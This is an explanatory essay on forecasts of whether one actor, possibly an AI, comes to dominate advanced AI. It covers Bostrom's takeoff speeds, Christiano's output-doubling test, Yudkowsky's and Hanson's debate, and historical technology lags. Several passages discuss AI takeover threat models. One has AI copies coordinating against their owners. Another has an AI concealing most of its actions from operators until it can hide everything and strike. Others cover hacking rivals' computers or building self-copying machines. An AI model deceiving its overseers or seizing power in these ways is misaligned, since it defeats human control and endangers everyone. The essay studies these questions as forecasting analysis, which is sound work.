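# How likely is it that one actor dominates advanced AI? Estimates under fast, moderate and slow takeoff

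## What the forecasts try to measure

Several companies and states are trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches humans at almost all cognitive tasks. Some researchers expect AGI to lead to superintelligence, AI far more capable than the best humans at almost all of those tasks. Whoever controls such a system, or the system itself if nobody controls it, might gain enough of an advantage in weapons, science and persuasion to overrule everyone else. Alternatively, several rivals might get there close together and hold each other in check, roughly as the nuclear powers do now. Since the early 2000s, philosophers, economists, AI researchers and amateur forecasters have tried to judge how likely each outcome is. Some have given percentages, but many have answered only in words.

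Much of the disagreement is about how fast AI will improve. Programmers use AI tools to write the software behind the next AI, so better AI can speed up AI research. *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, an essay about the researcher Tom Davidson's forecasting model, illustrates this loop with invented numbers. In its example, OpenAI's coding tool Codex might do 1 percent of the work of creating a new AI, and a later tool might do 5 or 50 percent. An AGI could by definition do all of it, in millions of copies working faster than people. Forecasters call the transition from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence "takeoff". The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in 2014 that a short takeoff favours a single winner, because the first project may complete it before any other has begun.

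### Takeoff speeds

In Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), a fast takeoff lasts minutes to days, a moderate one months or years, and a slow one decades or centuries. He measures from when a machine is roughly level with an ordinary adult to when a machine is far beyond the combined intelligence of humanity. The boundaries between the speeds are imprecise (a later chapter counts a takeoff of weeks as fast and one of many years as slow), and there is no agreed test for when a system has reached the start or end point. AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020), which lists the three speeds, describes the criteria for a takeoff as generally ambiguous.

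In a 2018 post, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano suggested a definition of "slow takeoff" that an economist could test. He proposed that "a complete 4 year interval in which world output doubles" should come "before the first 1 year interval in which world output doubles". An eight-year doubling should likewise come before a two-year doubling, and so on. Output that doubles in four years grows by about 19 percent a year. At 3 percent, closer to the usual pace, a doubling takes more than 23 years. So even Christiano's slow takeoff, which is slow only in that very fast growth comes before even faster growth, would be an economic upheaval without modern parallel.

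AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, looked for past cases in which world output doubled over some period without first doubling over a period four times as long. It found one between 4000 and 3000 BC and a probable one between 10,000 and 4000 BC, a period that includes the beginning of farming. The early figures are sparse, but if they are accurate, a fast takeoff in Christiano's sense would be the first such case in about five thousand years.

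The same future can count as a fast takeoff by Bostrom's definition and a slow one by Christiano's. Suppose AI systems that still fall short of humans in important ways spread through offices, laboratories and factories, and world output doubles over four years. In the fifth year, one system passes human level and becomes superintelligent over a weekend, after which output doubles again within months. Bostrom would call this takeoff fast because it took two days, while Christiano's test would class it as slow because the four-year doubling came first. *Soft-hard takeoff*, an entry on the personal wiki Issawiki, describes a similar future. Its author suggests discussing what happens before takeoff separately from the speed of takeoff, and thinks the first developer of AGI could still gain a massive advantage in such a world. A reader who takes "slow takeoff" in a forecast to mean decades of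 adjustment would badly misjudge this kind of future.

The opposite mismatch is also possible. *A slow takeoff might still look fast*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, describes AI that improves gradually for years but remains a tiny part of the economy until just before it transforms everything. In a reply, Christiano worked through a simplified economy in which total output is human output plus AI output. If human output is 100 and AI output triples every year, the first one-year doubling begins when AI output reaches 100, and it takes the total from 200 to 400. Over the four years before that, AI output grew from about 1 to 100 and the total from 101 to 200. A little ordinary human growth completes that earlier doubling, so the takeoff is slow. If AI output quadruples every year instead, the first one-year doubling begins when AI output is only 50, and it takes the total from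 150 to 300. The total had grown by only half in the preceding four years, so the takeoff is fast.

A modest change in one growth rate can thus change whether a takeoff counts as fast or slow. Christiano put the probability of a fast takeoff by his own test at 30 percent when he wrote the 2018 post and later at 40 to 50 percent, with almost all of that probability in worlds close to the boundary. He also expected some measures of world output to show a fast takeoff and others a slow one, depending on how accountants value AI research relative to other mental work. He thought human and AI labour would make each other more productive, an effect that the simple sum omits and that would spread the growth over a longer period.

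Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist, thinks economic output is the wrong measure. When Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) debated the definition, Yudkowsky mainly expected growth to stay near 5 percent a year until an AI abruptly killed everyone. At that rate output grows by about 22 percent in four years, so it would never double in that time. He argued that regulation and institutional habit keep new technology out of most of the economy, and would continue to do so until an AI was capable enough to bypass them. If he is right, a project could come close to dominance while growth statistics looked normal. Statisticians can apply Christiano's test, but Bostrom's measure, elapsed time, is closer to what matters in a race, which is whether a rival has time to catch up.

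Some writers call a takeoff "slow" when they mean smooth. *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"* criticises this usage because a smooth takeoff may well finish at an earlier date, since AI contributes to AI research from early on. Davidson measures takeoff from AI that could do 20 percent of jobs to AI that could do all of them. His *Takeoff speeds report* treats how fast capabilities improve separately from how fast they change the world.

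### Dominance and its near neighbours

Bostrom's term "decisive strategic advantage" means a lead in technology and other resources large enough to allow complete world domination, whether or not the actor who holds it uses it. In *Superintelligence 7*, Grace (2014) led an online reading group through the relevant chapter of Bostrom's book, and participants looked for historical examples. One proposed the Spanish conquests in the Americas, where Cortés and Pizarro each brought down an empire of millions with a few hundred men. Others objected that much of the Spanish success was due to imported diseases and local rebels. Daniel Kokotajlo, whose forecasts later became influential, answered that an AI might also win with human allies, perhaps as the adviser to one side in a war. The exchange shows that the concept is hard to apply even when the outcome is known, because an advantage that depends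 on allies and luck is hard to credit to the winner.

A singleton is a world order in which a single agency makes the decisions at the highest level. According to *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005), it can prevent any threat, internal or external, to its own existence and supremacy, and it can effectively control major features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory. All singletons can solve global coordination problems, such as arms races. The category is deliberately broad and would include a world dictatorship, a democratic world republic full of people pursuing their own goals, or a superintelligent machine that guarantees security and otherwise stays out of sight. A moral code could also qualify if it enforced itself and everyone adopted it.

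In a unipolar outcome, one actor (a company, a state, a coalition or an AI system) holds power that no combination of others can check. In a multipolar outcome, several actors keep enough power to check one another. *Outcomes of the geopolitical singularity*, another LessWrong post, uses "unipolar" only for a nation that has a decisive strategic advantage and uses it to control the future, and treats existential catastrophe as a separate outcome. If an AI seized the planet and killed its inhabitants, the outcome would be unipolar under the broader definition, because no other power would remain, but an existential catastrophe under the post's definitions.

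The terms come apart in cases that forecasters do have to think about.

| Case | Decisive strategic advantage? | Singleton? | Unipolar or multipolar? |
|---|---|---|---|
| An actor could dominate but refrains | Yes | Only if it can still stop every challenger | Unipolar while the power lasts |
| States form a world government by treaty | No single state needs one | Yes, if the government can enforce its decisions on all members | Unipolar, with the government as the one actor |
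| Different owners run copies of one AI | Not for any owner; perhaps for the copies together | Only if the copies act together and can overrule everyone else | Multipolar if they obey their owners |
| One country leads, with rival firms inside it | Perhaps for the country, not for a firm | Only if its government can overrule the rest of the world | Depends on whether countries or firms count |
| A developer leads by six months | Only if six months is enough to win | Only if the developer makes the lead permanent | Multipolar unless the lead is decisive |

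The usual example of an unused advantage is the United States, which alone had nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949 and did not use them to rule the world. Nearly seventy years later, well-informed members of Grace's reading group disagreed about whether this advantage had been decisive. One thought that an early attack on Soviet cities, followed by rapid production of more bombs, might have brought world domination. Another replied that the Soviet Union had recovered from losing much of its army, territory and industry in 1941 and 1942, and that losing a few cities would not have crippled it. Forecasters who estimate the chance that a future actor will leave a decisive advantage unused must also judge whether the advantage would be decisive, and they have less evidence.

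An actor that rarely interferes with others can also be a singleton. It still holds the top level of power in Bostrom's sense if it could stop any challenger at any time, but it gives up that position if it lets rivals grow strong enough to resist it.

A treaty could produce a singleton without conquest or a single winner. The resulting government would need the means to detect violations and overrule its most powerful members. The United Nations lacks those means, and Bostrom counted it as a limited form of world government. He also did not count a government of Earth as a singleton if independent space colonies lay within its reach. The treaty case matters for forecasts because better international cooperation could raise the chance of a singleton while lowering the chance that one company or country overpowers the others.

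When different owners run copies of one AI, the number of actors depends on whose goals the copies pursue. If each copy faithfully serves the company or ministry that runs it, the owners hold the power and each counts as a separate actor. If the copies share a goal and coordinate to pursue it against their owners' wishes, they are effectively one actor. Bostrom allowed for something close to this when he wrote that individuals and cultures with the same fundamental values could together amount to one agency. Common code alone is weaker evidence of a single actor, since two copies with different instructions may work against each other.

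When one country leads in AI but has several rival firms, it counts as a single actor only if its government can direct them. Grace observed that the United States, a large fraction of the world, might have dominated through its nuclear monopoly, but that any small group inside the project would have found this hard. Similarly, a government that can seize AI laboratories' computers and command their staff can turn several companies into one national actor, but a government that depends on those companies for its own security may not be able to.

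A six-month lead means the runner-up needs six months to reach the leader's current position. How much power that gives the leader depends on the speed of takeoff. If AI improves gradually over thirty years, six months may give the leader only a somewhat better product. If the whole takeoff lasts six months, the leader could finish it before the runner-up starts. Even a decisive lead can lapse without producing a singleton. *Outcomes of the geopolitical singularity* treats it as implausible that several groups would each hold a decisive strategic advantage at different times without using it to entrench themselves. The American nuclear monopoly is some evidence against the assumption that holders would use such an advantage, but only if that monopoly was decisive.

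### What a question has to fix

A probability of "dominance" means little unless the question writer specifies who counts as one actor, whether ability is enough or actual control is required, by what date, for how long, and who judges. Suppose that in 2035 three American companies have AI far ahead of anything elsewhere. The US government could use it to disarm every other country but doesn't, and Chinese developers catch up by 2037. If the actors are companies, no single actor dominated. If they are countries, the United States dominated for two years if ability is enough, but not if control is required. If the question closed in 2034, the answer would be no in either case. A forecaster who foresaw all of this could have given a very high or a very low probability, depending on how the question was defined.

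The definition of "actor" has to include alliances and AI systems as well as firms and states. People might unite behind one government while their AI systems split into opposing groups, or the AI systems might cooperate while the governments that own them remain enemies. If a survey asks only about "organisations", respondents can't tell how to answer in either case.

The ability to take control is the better standard for anyone worried about what a leader might do soon, but outsiders may be unable to see that ability, and the leader has reasons to hide it. Actual control is easier to observe. However, a forecast that counts only actual control excludes a powerful actor that has not yet acted, so it gives a lower probability even though the world is no safer.

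An estimate of dominance by a fixed date depends partly on when the forecaster expects AGI. A low probability by 2040 may mean that she expects power to stay divided, or only that she expects AGI in 2060. A question writer can separate the two by setting the deadline relative to an event, such as five years after the first AGI, but must then define the first AGI. An estimate with no date covers the entire future. Bostrom judged in 2005 that intelligent life originating on Earth would more likely than not form a singleton eventually. That judgement includes singletons formed by treaty or by gradual agreement on values, at any time and any takeoff speed, so it is not comparable to an estimate that one company will take over within a few decades.

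Duration matters for similar reasons. A forecaster may expect fierce competition for ten years and a single winner after that. If she is asked only whether the world will be multipolar, she more or less has to give an average that describes neither period. Requiring dominance to last for a long minimum period excludes brief leads, but it also means waiting longer for an answer.

To decide whether dominance has occurred, question writers can appoint a panel when no statistic is adequate, or they can ask about something measurable, such as one developer's share of the world's AI computing power. A panel can consider hidden capabilities and informal influence, but its members may disagree, as the nuclear example suggests. A measurable proxy is easy to resolve but may not capture dominance, because a developer can own most of the computers and still be under a government's control. Forecasts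 of dominance also have a problem that forecasts of elections or prices do not. The winner might control the judges, or nobody might be left to collect on a correct prediction, so forecasters who care about their scores have less reason to take that outcome seriously.

### Conditional and unconditional estimates

An unconditional estimate is the probability a forecaster gives to one actor dominating advanced AI, taking all possible takeoff speeds into account. A conditional estimate is the probability of dominance assuming something else, such as a fast takeoff. Two people can agree that a fast takeoff would very probably leave one winner and still have very different unconditional estimates, because they disagree about how likely a fast takeoff is. To combine conditional estimates into an unconditional one, a forecaster also needs a probability for each takeoff speed.

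Researchers use conditional questions to find out which earlier events would change an expert's mind about a later one. The Forecasting Research Institute interviewed 24 people for a project on AI risk between May 2022 and October 2023 and arranged such questions in what it calls conditional trees. The answers do not show that the earlier event would cause the later one. For example, a takeoff that lasts a weekend might follow from a discovery that one laboratory kept secret, and the secrecy might then be a bigger reason than the speed that one actor dominates.

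Forecasts also need to define takeoff speed as carefully as they define dominance. "Slow takeoff" can mean decades between human-level AI and superintelligence, or a four-year doubling of world output followed by a few days of very rapid progress, and a forecaster could reasonably give very different probabilities of dominance for the two. Only the estimates for the kind of takeoff that happens will eventually be tested.

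## Bostrom in 2014: a fast takeoff has one winner

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) gave the best-known forecasts of dominance, one for each of his three takeoff speeds. His argument in chapter 5 starts from past races for important technologies, in which the leader was typically a few months to a few years ahead of its nearest rival. If an AI can go from human level to superintelligence in less time than that, the leading project will have a superintelligence before any rival's AI surpasses human level. Bostrom thought that whoever controlled the first superintelligence would probably have a decisive strategic advantage and could use it to disable competing projects, so one project would prevail.

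### The verdict for each speed

Bostrom gave no percentages for these outcomes. In a fast takeoff, the first project would almost certainly finish its takeoff before any other started. A moderate takeoff "could easily go either way". In a slow takeoff, several projects would very likely be in takeoff at once, and plausibly none would ever get far enough ahead to overwhelm the others. He considered a slow takeoff improbable but possible, so his overall expectation depended mostly on the fast and moderate cases.

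These verdicts are about how many projects would be in takeoff at the same time. For one project to dominate, its superintelligence must also be able to defeat everyone who lacks one, which Bostrom called probable. He was therefore presumably less confident in a single winner after a fast takeoff than "almost certainly" suggests. The verdicts are also weak evidence of what he thinks now, because they date from 2014 and the book's preface warns that many of its points are probably wrong.

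Suppose the runner-up is six months behind the leader. The table shows how far it has got when the leader finishes.

| Length of takeoff | Runner-up's position when the leader finishes | Bostrom's verdict for that speed |
|---|---|---|
| One week | 25 weeks from starting | Almost certainly only one project in takeoff |
| One year | Six months in, six months to go | Could go either way |
| Twenty years | Nineteen and a half years in, six months to go | Very likely several projects in takeoff together |

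In the twenty-year case, both systems will have been far beyond human level for some time by then, unless most of the progress comes at the very end.

### How a small lead can grow

The one-year case is so uncertain because most of the progress may well come at the end. Bostrom expected growth to speed up after what he called the crossover, when the AI starts contributing more to its own improvement than its developers and the rest of the world do. In his example, a project needs nine months to get from human level to the crossover and three more to reach superintelligence. A leader with a six-month head start finishes in month 12. The runner-up reaches the crossover only in month 15, so for three months the leader has a superintelligence while the runner-up's system still depends mainly on human engineers. He compared the two projects to cyclists climbing a hill, where the gap widens once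 the one in front starts down the other side.

A simple model from chapter 4 of the book shows how large the gap could become. The rate at which an AI's capability *I* grows is the skilled effort that goes into improving it, divided by how hard it is to improve:

d*I*/d*t* = effort / difficulty

Before the crossover, people supply a constant effort *c* and capability doubles every 18 months. Constant effort can produce steady doublings only if the difficulty falls as capability rises, so the model sets difficulty equal to 1/*I*. After the crossover, the AI adds effort equal to its own capability, which gives

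d*I*/d*t* = (*c* + *I*) × *I*

The next doubling takes only 7.5 months, and within 18 months capability is a thousand times its level at the crossover. If a runner-up follows the same curve six months later, the leader is 1.26 times as capable as the runner-up when it reaches the crossover. By the time the leader has grown a thousandfold, the runner-up is at less than four times the crossover level, so the leader is about 260 times as capable. With a one-month lead, the leader is only 4 percent more capable at the crossover, but about 40 times as capable once it has grown a thousandfold.

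These factors depend on the assumption that improvement keeps getting easier. Bostrom also considered a case in which the difficulty stays constant and growth is exponential, so the ratio between the leader and a follower doesn't change. If capability doubles every 18 months, a six-month lead puts the leader ahead by a factor of 1.26, which is hardly enough to dominate. If it doubles every month, the same lead gives a factor of 64. Exponential growth can therefore still make a lead decisive, but only if the doubling time is much shorter than the lead.

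Grace pointed out that before the crossover, most of an AI's improvement comes from outside it, so the rest of the world is probably improving about as fast. If so, the leader would have to gain most of its lead over its rivals after the crossover.

### Lags in earlier technology races

Bostrom took his typical lags from six races between the United States and the Soviet Union.

| Technology | Leader | Follower | Lag in months |
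|---|---|---|---|
| Fission bomb | United States, 1945 | Soviet Union, 1949 | 49 |
| Fusion bomb | United States, 1952 | Soviet Union, 1953 or 1955 | 36 |
| Satellite launch | Soviet Union, 1957 | United States, 1958 | 4 |
| Human spaceflight | Soviet Union, 1961 | United States, 1961 | 1 |
| Intercontinental missile | United States, 1959 | Soviet Union, 1960 | 4 |
| Missile with several independently aimed warheads | United States, 1970 | Soviet Union, 1975 | 60 |

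All six lags are longer than a one-week takeoff and shorter than a twenty-year one. Three of them are longer than a one-year takeoff and three are shorter, which fits the verdict that a moderate takeoff could go either way.

Six cases are not many, though, and the lags depend on what counts as catching up. The 36-month lag for the fusion bomb ends with a Soviet test in 1955 in which fusion supplied most of the power. If it ended with the 1953 Soviet test of a bomb with some fusion reactions, the lag would be under a year. Bostrom acknowledged that such gaps are often somewhat arbitrary. Lags are even harder to measure in AI, because developers release software in instalments and competing systems are good at different things.

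Bombs and rockets also need factories, test sites and rare materials, which slow a follower even when it knows what to build. Bostrom thought mathematical inventions might be a closer match for AI. British government cryptographers knew two of the main ideas of public-key cryptography, which lets strangers communicate securely, in the early 1970s, but academics didn't publish them until 1976 and 1978. So a secret lead of several years is possible in a field that needs little equipment, though the academics might have caught up sooner if they had known they were in a race.

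Over the long run, lags have shrunk. China kept its monopoly on silk for more than two thousand years, and Europeans took about a thousand years to master porcelain. Bostrom thought globalisation and surveillance might shorten lags further, but he expected that some gap would probably remain because one team will have better staff or better luck. He also noted that if finishing times follow a normal distribution, the gap between first and second place shrinks only slowly as more competitors join. With a standard deviation of one year, the expected gap is about 13 months with two projects, 8 months with five and just over 4 months with a hundred. These numbers assume that the projects are independent. Projects that copy one another or hire each other's staff will finish closer together.

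The evidence better supports an expected lead of months than one of years. A lead of months is more than enough for one actor to dominate if takeoff lasts a week, but the historical record does little to settle whether it would be enough if takeoff lasts a year or two.

### Copying, theft and seizure

Imitation helps whoever is behind, but Bostrom thought it might help less if the gap became large enough, just as a cyclist who falls too far back loses the shelter of the riders in front. The follower may no longer understand the leader's methods, or may lack the technology those methods require. The leader may also sabotage its rivals or get better at keeping secrets. An AI whose parts all shared its goals would have an advantage in keeping secrets, since it would have no resentful employees for a competitor to hire or bribe.

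Bostrom conceded in an endnote that an AI in its early stages might be especially easy to steal, because a thief could send it over a network or carry it out on a memory stick. Someone who stole a finished AI would need only computers to run it, though possibly a great many, whereas someone who steals a bomb design still has to make the uranium or plutonium.

Bostrom argued that a rival might need many months to switch to a better approach even if it could watch the leader closely. A member of Grace's reading group doubted this, asking why a rival that could get the leader's code couldn't just run it. Another participant answered that the rival might take a while to accept that its own approach was losing, and that the code might not suit its computers. These are good reasons to expect a delay when a rival has to rebuild the system from what it has observed, but much weaker ones when it has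 a working copy and similar machines. In that case, the leader's security matters more than its original head start.

Governments might take the lead away from a frontrunner. Bostrom listed taxation, seizure and antitrust law among the dangers, and expected states to try to nationalise any project on their territory that seemed close to takeoff. A powerful state might also try to acquire a foreign project through espionage, bribery, threats or conquest, or destroy the project if that failed. Governments would have to notice the project in time, and Bostrom thought intelligence agencies were not looking very hard in 2014 and might miss the signs, particularly if the breakthrough came early.

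If a government nationalises the leading company, there is still a single winner, but it is a state, whereas if a foreign government destroys the leading project, the race stays open for longer. In a takeoff of days, either government would have to act before the takeoff began, because it would have little time to decide what to do afterwards.

### Can takeoff be that short?

Bostrom gave several reasons for expecting a takeoff to take less than decades. A single missing insight might delay human-level AI for years, and once somebody found it, the AI might jump from below human level to far above it. Developers might be able to run a working program on much more hardware. An AI that had learned to read well might quickly absorb the contents of the internet. Past the crossover, the AI's own work would speed up its improvement.

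*Critique of Superintelligence Part 2*, an essay from 2018, objects that these arguments are circular, since each yields a takeoff of days only by assuming that some crucial component improves within days. It adds that developers with a promising AI would already be using nearly all the hardware they could get, leaving little room for a sudden expansion. And an AI's ability to absorb data quickly, it says, shows how fast that AI can learn, not how fast anyone can design a better one. Bostrom had partly anticipated the point about hardware. He allowed that the first human-level AI might come from a large project running on supercomputers that would be expensive to multiply.

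The objections are fairly strong against a takeoff of hours or days that starts from human-level engineering. They are weaker against the rest of the argument, which requires only that takeoff be shorter than the leading project's lead over its rivals. If that lead were three years, a one-year takeoff would be short enough. Someone who rules out a takeoff of days could therefore still expect one winner, if they expect one project to be well ahead.

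Turning intelligence into power also takes time. According to *Critique of Superintelligence Part 2*, a superintelligence would need physical experiments to develop new weapons, and then factories, energy, raw materials and legal permits, which could take years or decades. A commenter replied that an AI might order proteins by post and have them assemble into tiny self-copying machines, which could multiply within hours. Others questioned whether such machines could survive among natural microbes or gather enough material unnoticed.

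If power requires factories, a forecaster should compare the leader's head start with the length of takeoff plus the time needed to build the factories. A runner-up six months behind might then have its own superintelligence before the leader's weapons were ready. But the leader might not need weapons. Bostrom also considered hacking and persuasion, and an AI that could shut down its rivals' computers would need far less construction. Whether a short lead is enough might therefore depend more on how secure those computers are than on how quickly the leader can build factories.

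### Would the winner take over?

A project with a decisive advantage might choose not to use it. When the United States had a nuclear monopoly after 1945, some prominent intellectuals, including Bertrand Russell and the mathematician John von Neumann, favoured attacking the Soviet Union or threatening to. The government instead proposed the Baruch plan of 1946, which would have placed nuclear technology under an international agency and removed the great powers' vetoes on nuclear matters. Stalin rejected the plan because the Soviet Union's opponents could easily outvote it in the United Nations.

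Bostrom thought an AI would be less likely than a human group to hold back from a takeover, partly because people are cautious with what they already have. Few people would bet everything they own on an even chance of doubling it, and a state would not normally risk all its territory for a 10 percent chance of ten times as much. An AI that always had a use for more resources might accept such bets. People also follow moral rules and social roles that an AI might not share. And they know that revolutions often turn out badly, whereas a superintelligence might predict the result of a takeover with more confidence.

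Conspirators also fear one another. Bostrom imagined a group of a hundred people in which sixty could seize power from the other forty. Thirty-five of the sixty could then push out the remaining twenty-five, and twenty of those thirty-five could push out the other fifteen. So each of the original hundred has a reason to keep the existing rules. A single AI with one set of goals would not have this problem, although a committee that controlled an AI still might.

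The last consideration, which also applies to human leaders, is the harm that taking over the world would cause. Conquering the world with nuclear weapons in the late 1940s would have killed enormous numbers of people. A country with a far greater technological lead would find taking over much more tempting, because it might be able to disarm every other country without hurting anyone, or persuade their populations to disarm voluntarily.

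Except for cost, these are mostly reasons why human restraint need not apply to an AI, and they do not establish that it won't. An AI trained to be cautious, or one with modest goals, might leave its advantage unused. The strength of this step therefore depends on the winning AI's goals, which we cannot infer from the lengths of leads and takeoffs.

### Yudkowsky's case for one local winner

Six years before the book, Yudkowsky had defended a more extreme view in a debate with the economist Robin Hanson, mostly in blog posts. He expected a single AI to improve itself until it was far more capable than the rest of the world. His main addition to the argument was to explain why the gains would stay with that AI.

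In *Total Nano Domination* (2008), one of these posts, Yudkowsky considered why no country had used a lead in computing to take over the world. Computer makers depend on other companies for chips, electricity and most of their research. A firm that improves its own small part of the industry speeds up overall progress only slightly, and its suppliers and customers share the benefit. A project that produced everything it needed could use each improvement to make the next one, and keep the results. An AI that did its own research would come close to being self-sufficient in this way.

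Yudkowsky illustrated how unstable a race could become by imagining several countries trying to run copies of human minds on very fast computers. One succeeds a day before the others. Its digital researchers think ten thousand times as fast as people, so an hour gives them about a year of work, which they use to become ten times faster. The next hour gives them about ten years, and they speed up tenfold again. The remaining 22 hours of their lead then give them about 2,500 years of research. Yudkowsky did not expect this particular future, but if anything like it is possible, a one-day lead could be decisive, and the lags of months in Bostrom's table would be far more than a leader needed.

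In another post from 2008, *Permitted Possibilities and Locality*, Yudkowsky argued that AIs with different designs would find it very hard to exchange what they had learned. The AI programs of the time shared data and a few general methods, but almost never learned knowledge, so he expected each AI to keep its own improvements. This argument is weaker now, because many developers start from a model that someone else trained and published, and most leading language models use variants of the same basic design. He added that even if AIs did trade freely with each other, humans would be too slow to take part. In that case people might lose control, but power would be divided among many AIs.

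Yudkowsky thought a smooth takeoff unlikely because self-improvement feeds back into itself. If each improvement leads to too little further improvement, progress dies out, and if it leads to more, progress explodes. Steady growth at a pace people could follow would require diminishing returns of exactly the right strength. He declined to turn this argument into a quantitative forecast because he thought sudden insights and bottlenecks would make it unreliable.

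Hanson summarised the position as one AI going from unimportant to world domination within about a week, which he took to mean growth by a factor of more than 10²⁰. Yudkowsky corrected him, saying he expected that it would take years to bring an AI to the critical point, and that the AI would then improve between a hundredfold and a millionfold before it acquired advanced nanotechnology. On this account, rivals would have years to keep up, and the winner would be whoever reached the critical point first. Earlier in the debate, Hanson had objected that models of explosive growth are easy to write down, but that very few things in the real world have ever grown that way.

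## Christiano and Hanson: several competing actors by default

In October 2014, Christiano replied to Bostrom in a guest contribution to Grace's reading group. He pointed out that new technologies usually spread around the world, or in wartime to a single country or coalition, rather than letting a small group dominate. Anyone who expects one actor to dominate AI therefore has to explain why AI would be unusual.

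### Why inventions usually spread

A small group with better technology will still do further research more slowly than everyone else combined, unless the technology makes up for the difference in size. Christiano therefore expected larger groups to overtake it. He also thought the small group would usually sell or license its invention before that happened, because a technology is worth more when more people use it. Selling during a war might strengthen the enemy, but a country at war also gains by equipping its allies. Christiano expected coalitions to form and share technology until at most a handful of factions remained. One of those factions might still win in the end.

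Grace added the example of writing. A sole inventor might have considered hoarding it, because writing speeds up further invention, but that would probably have been a mistake. She also noted that if a developer sold adapted versions of its AI to many organisations, the AI would in a sense have taken over the world, but on behalf of much of society.

The comparison with writing is imperfect because writing is of little use until other people can read, whereas an AI that does research is useful to its owner even if nobody else has it. A developer therefore has more to gain from hoarding a research AI than from hoarding most inventions.

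### The 10,000-fold figure

Christiano estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need "something like a 10,000-fold increase in productivity" to outcompete the rest of the world. If the team's output starts out worth about what it spends, that increase would raise it to $10 trillion a year, about an eighth of 2014 world output, which was roughly $80 trillion. Christiano acknowledged in a comment that this was only a modest fraction, so the 10,000-fold figure is a rough minimum. He called such an increase conceivable but unlikely, and gave no probability.

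Budgets are far larger now than they were then. Suppose a leading developer spends $70 billion a year and the world produces $120 trillion, round numbers that roughly fit late 2026. The table shows how much more productive each team would have to become to reach three targets, assuming world military spending of $1.8 trillion in 2014 and $3 trillion now.

| Target | Team with $1 billion in 2014 | Developer with $70 billion in 2026 |
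|---|---|---|
| One-eighth of world output | 10,000-fold | About 210-fold |
| All of world output | 80,000-fold | About 1,700-fold |
| World military spending | 1,800-fold | About 43-fold |

The larger budget cuts the required rise in productivity by a factor of nearly 50, to 210-fold, but the leader still has to achieve it before others catch up. A 210-fold rise is a little under eight doublings, so a developer with a six-month lead would have to double its productivity every three and a half weeks to finish before its rival started. With a two-year lead, it would have about three months for each doubling. In Bostrom's accelerating model, a six-month lead turns into a 260-fold gap in capability, which would be enough for the 2026 developer but far too little for the 2014 team.

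The illustration probably makes dominance look easier than it is. Much of a developer's budget pays for computers that serve customers, and better research would not multiply its factories and power plants at the same rate. Its rivals have also grown, so it would face several companies with comparable resources. Governments will also notice a company that spends $70 billion a year. Still, the original figure was for a tiny team against the whole world, and the leading developers are no longer tiny. Dominance would be easier still for the United States, which already produces about a quarter of world output, and Christiano has conceded that major nations are a harder case for his argument.

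A member of the reading group thought even the original hurdle was too high. He argued that a project seeking dominance might need to beat only the world's armed forces, or could steal wealth faster than the world economy creates it. Christiano replied that a 1,000-fold rise would still leave a billion-dollar team smaller than the world's militaries, and that a thief would have to be better at theft than everyone else. He thought that AI was better suited to production than to war, and that if a firm did become economically dominant, others would be more likely to seize its assets by force than let it rob the world. Budget growth has weakened his point about military spending, since a 43-fold rise would now be enough, but has if anything strengthened his point about seizure, because a larger company is easier to find.

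### The exception for a sudden jump

Christiano did agree with Bostrom that a very fast rise in capability could give one project a decisive advantage, especially if it surprised most of the world. The value of different resources might also change abruptly. If AI research suddenly became most of what mattered, a company could go from holding 0.01 percent of the world's resources to holding 90 percent. He thought this was not very likely, and that clearer communication could make it less likely. Without such a rapid change, he saw little reason to treat AI differently from other technologies.

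He also conceded that a sophisticated AI might do reasonably well in an all-out conflict in 2014, because the world was then completely unprepared. He said he would be quite surprised if this were still true once human-level AI looked plausible. In Patel's interview *Paul Christiano* (2026), however, he said that security at the leading laboratories was too weak, and that risk assessment and governance were probably not mature enough to detect when things started to go wrong.

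### Near-equals in a slow takeoff

Christiano's 2018 essay on takeoff speeds, which introduced the test based on doublings of world output, argues that before anyone builds an incredibly intelligent AI, someone will probably build a slightly worse one. Because that AI would bring almost as much growth and military capability, Christiano doubted that growth would jump suddenly. In a fast takeoff, growth would go from 3 percent a year to 3,000 percent without a period of 30 percent growth in between, and whoever built AGI would have a decisive strategic advantage. In a slow takeoff, other actors would already have AI nearly as good as the leader's, so a developer that restricted its AI for safety would be too weak relative to its rivals to change the course of events.

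Even if several actors are nearly equal at one moment, one could still come to dominate later. Issawiki suggests Christiano might reply that the runners-up can fight back fairly effectively and will soon reach the leader's current level, although the leader will have advanced by then. This reply works if defence is not much harder than attack and the leader does not pull away in the meantime, whereas in Bostrom's accelerating model the leader does pull away.

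Christiano expected gradual progress mainly because developers work directly on making AI useful, and abilities that many people are trying to improve tend to improve steadily. Human evolution looks like a counterexample, because a fairly small change from an ape's brain eventually led to spaceflight. Christiano answered that evolution had not been selecting apes for their usefulness in technology, so this trait could change very quickly, whereas traits under selection change continuously.

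In their 2021 debate, Yudkowsky objected that a system with 95 percent of the necessary ideas need not have even 10 percent of the effect. He asked which earlier company had 95 percent of Jeff Bezos's ideas and a tenth of Amazon's market value. He also imagined an AI that could hide 95 percent of what it was doing. It would do nothing suspicious because its operators would catch it, but a slightly better AI that could hide everything would strike. In such a case, a rival could be close behind in capability and still be too late.

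Around the time of the debate, Christiano put the chance of the kind of world Yudkowsky described at 10 to 20 percent. Like his higher figures for a fast takeoff by his own test, this is an estimate of how likely his exception is to apply, not how likely one actor is to dominate.

The engineer Eric Drexler, quoted on Issawiki, found it extremely implausible that high-level AI would arrive before AI that could be decisive in the hands of an ingenious, well-funded group. If he is right, gradual progress might only make the danger of a single winner arrive earlier, while humans still control the technology.

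### Hanson on local explosions

Hanson has long accepted that machines may become much smarter than people and that the whole economy may then grow much faster, but he doubts that one initially small project could outgrow everyone else. His *Foom Justifies AI Risk Efforts Now* (2017) describes what such a "local explosion" would require. A small team must find a major improvement in its AI's design, and the improved AI must help it find several more while other teams improve much less. Within hours to months, the team and its AI must become better than the rest of the world combined at stealing resources or at innovation.

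This separates the speed of takeoff from the number of winners. If every developer's AI became a thousand times as capable in the same week, the takeoff would be fast by Bostrom's definition, but no developer would have gained on another. For one actor to dominate, the gains must also stay with that actor.

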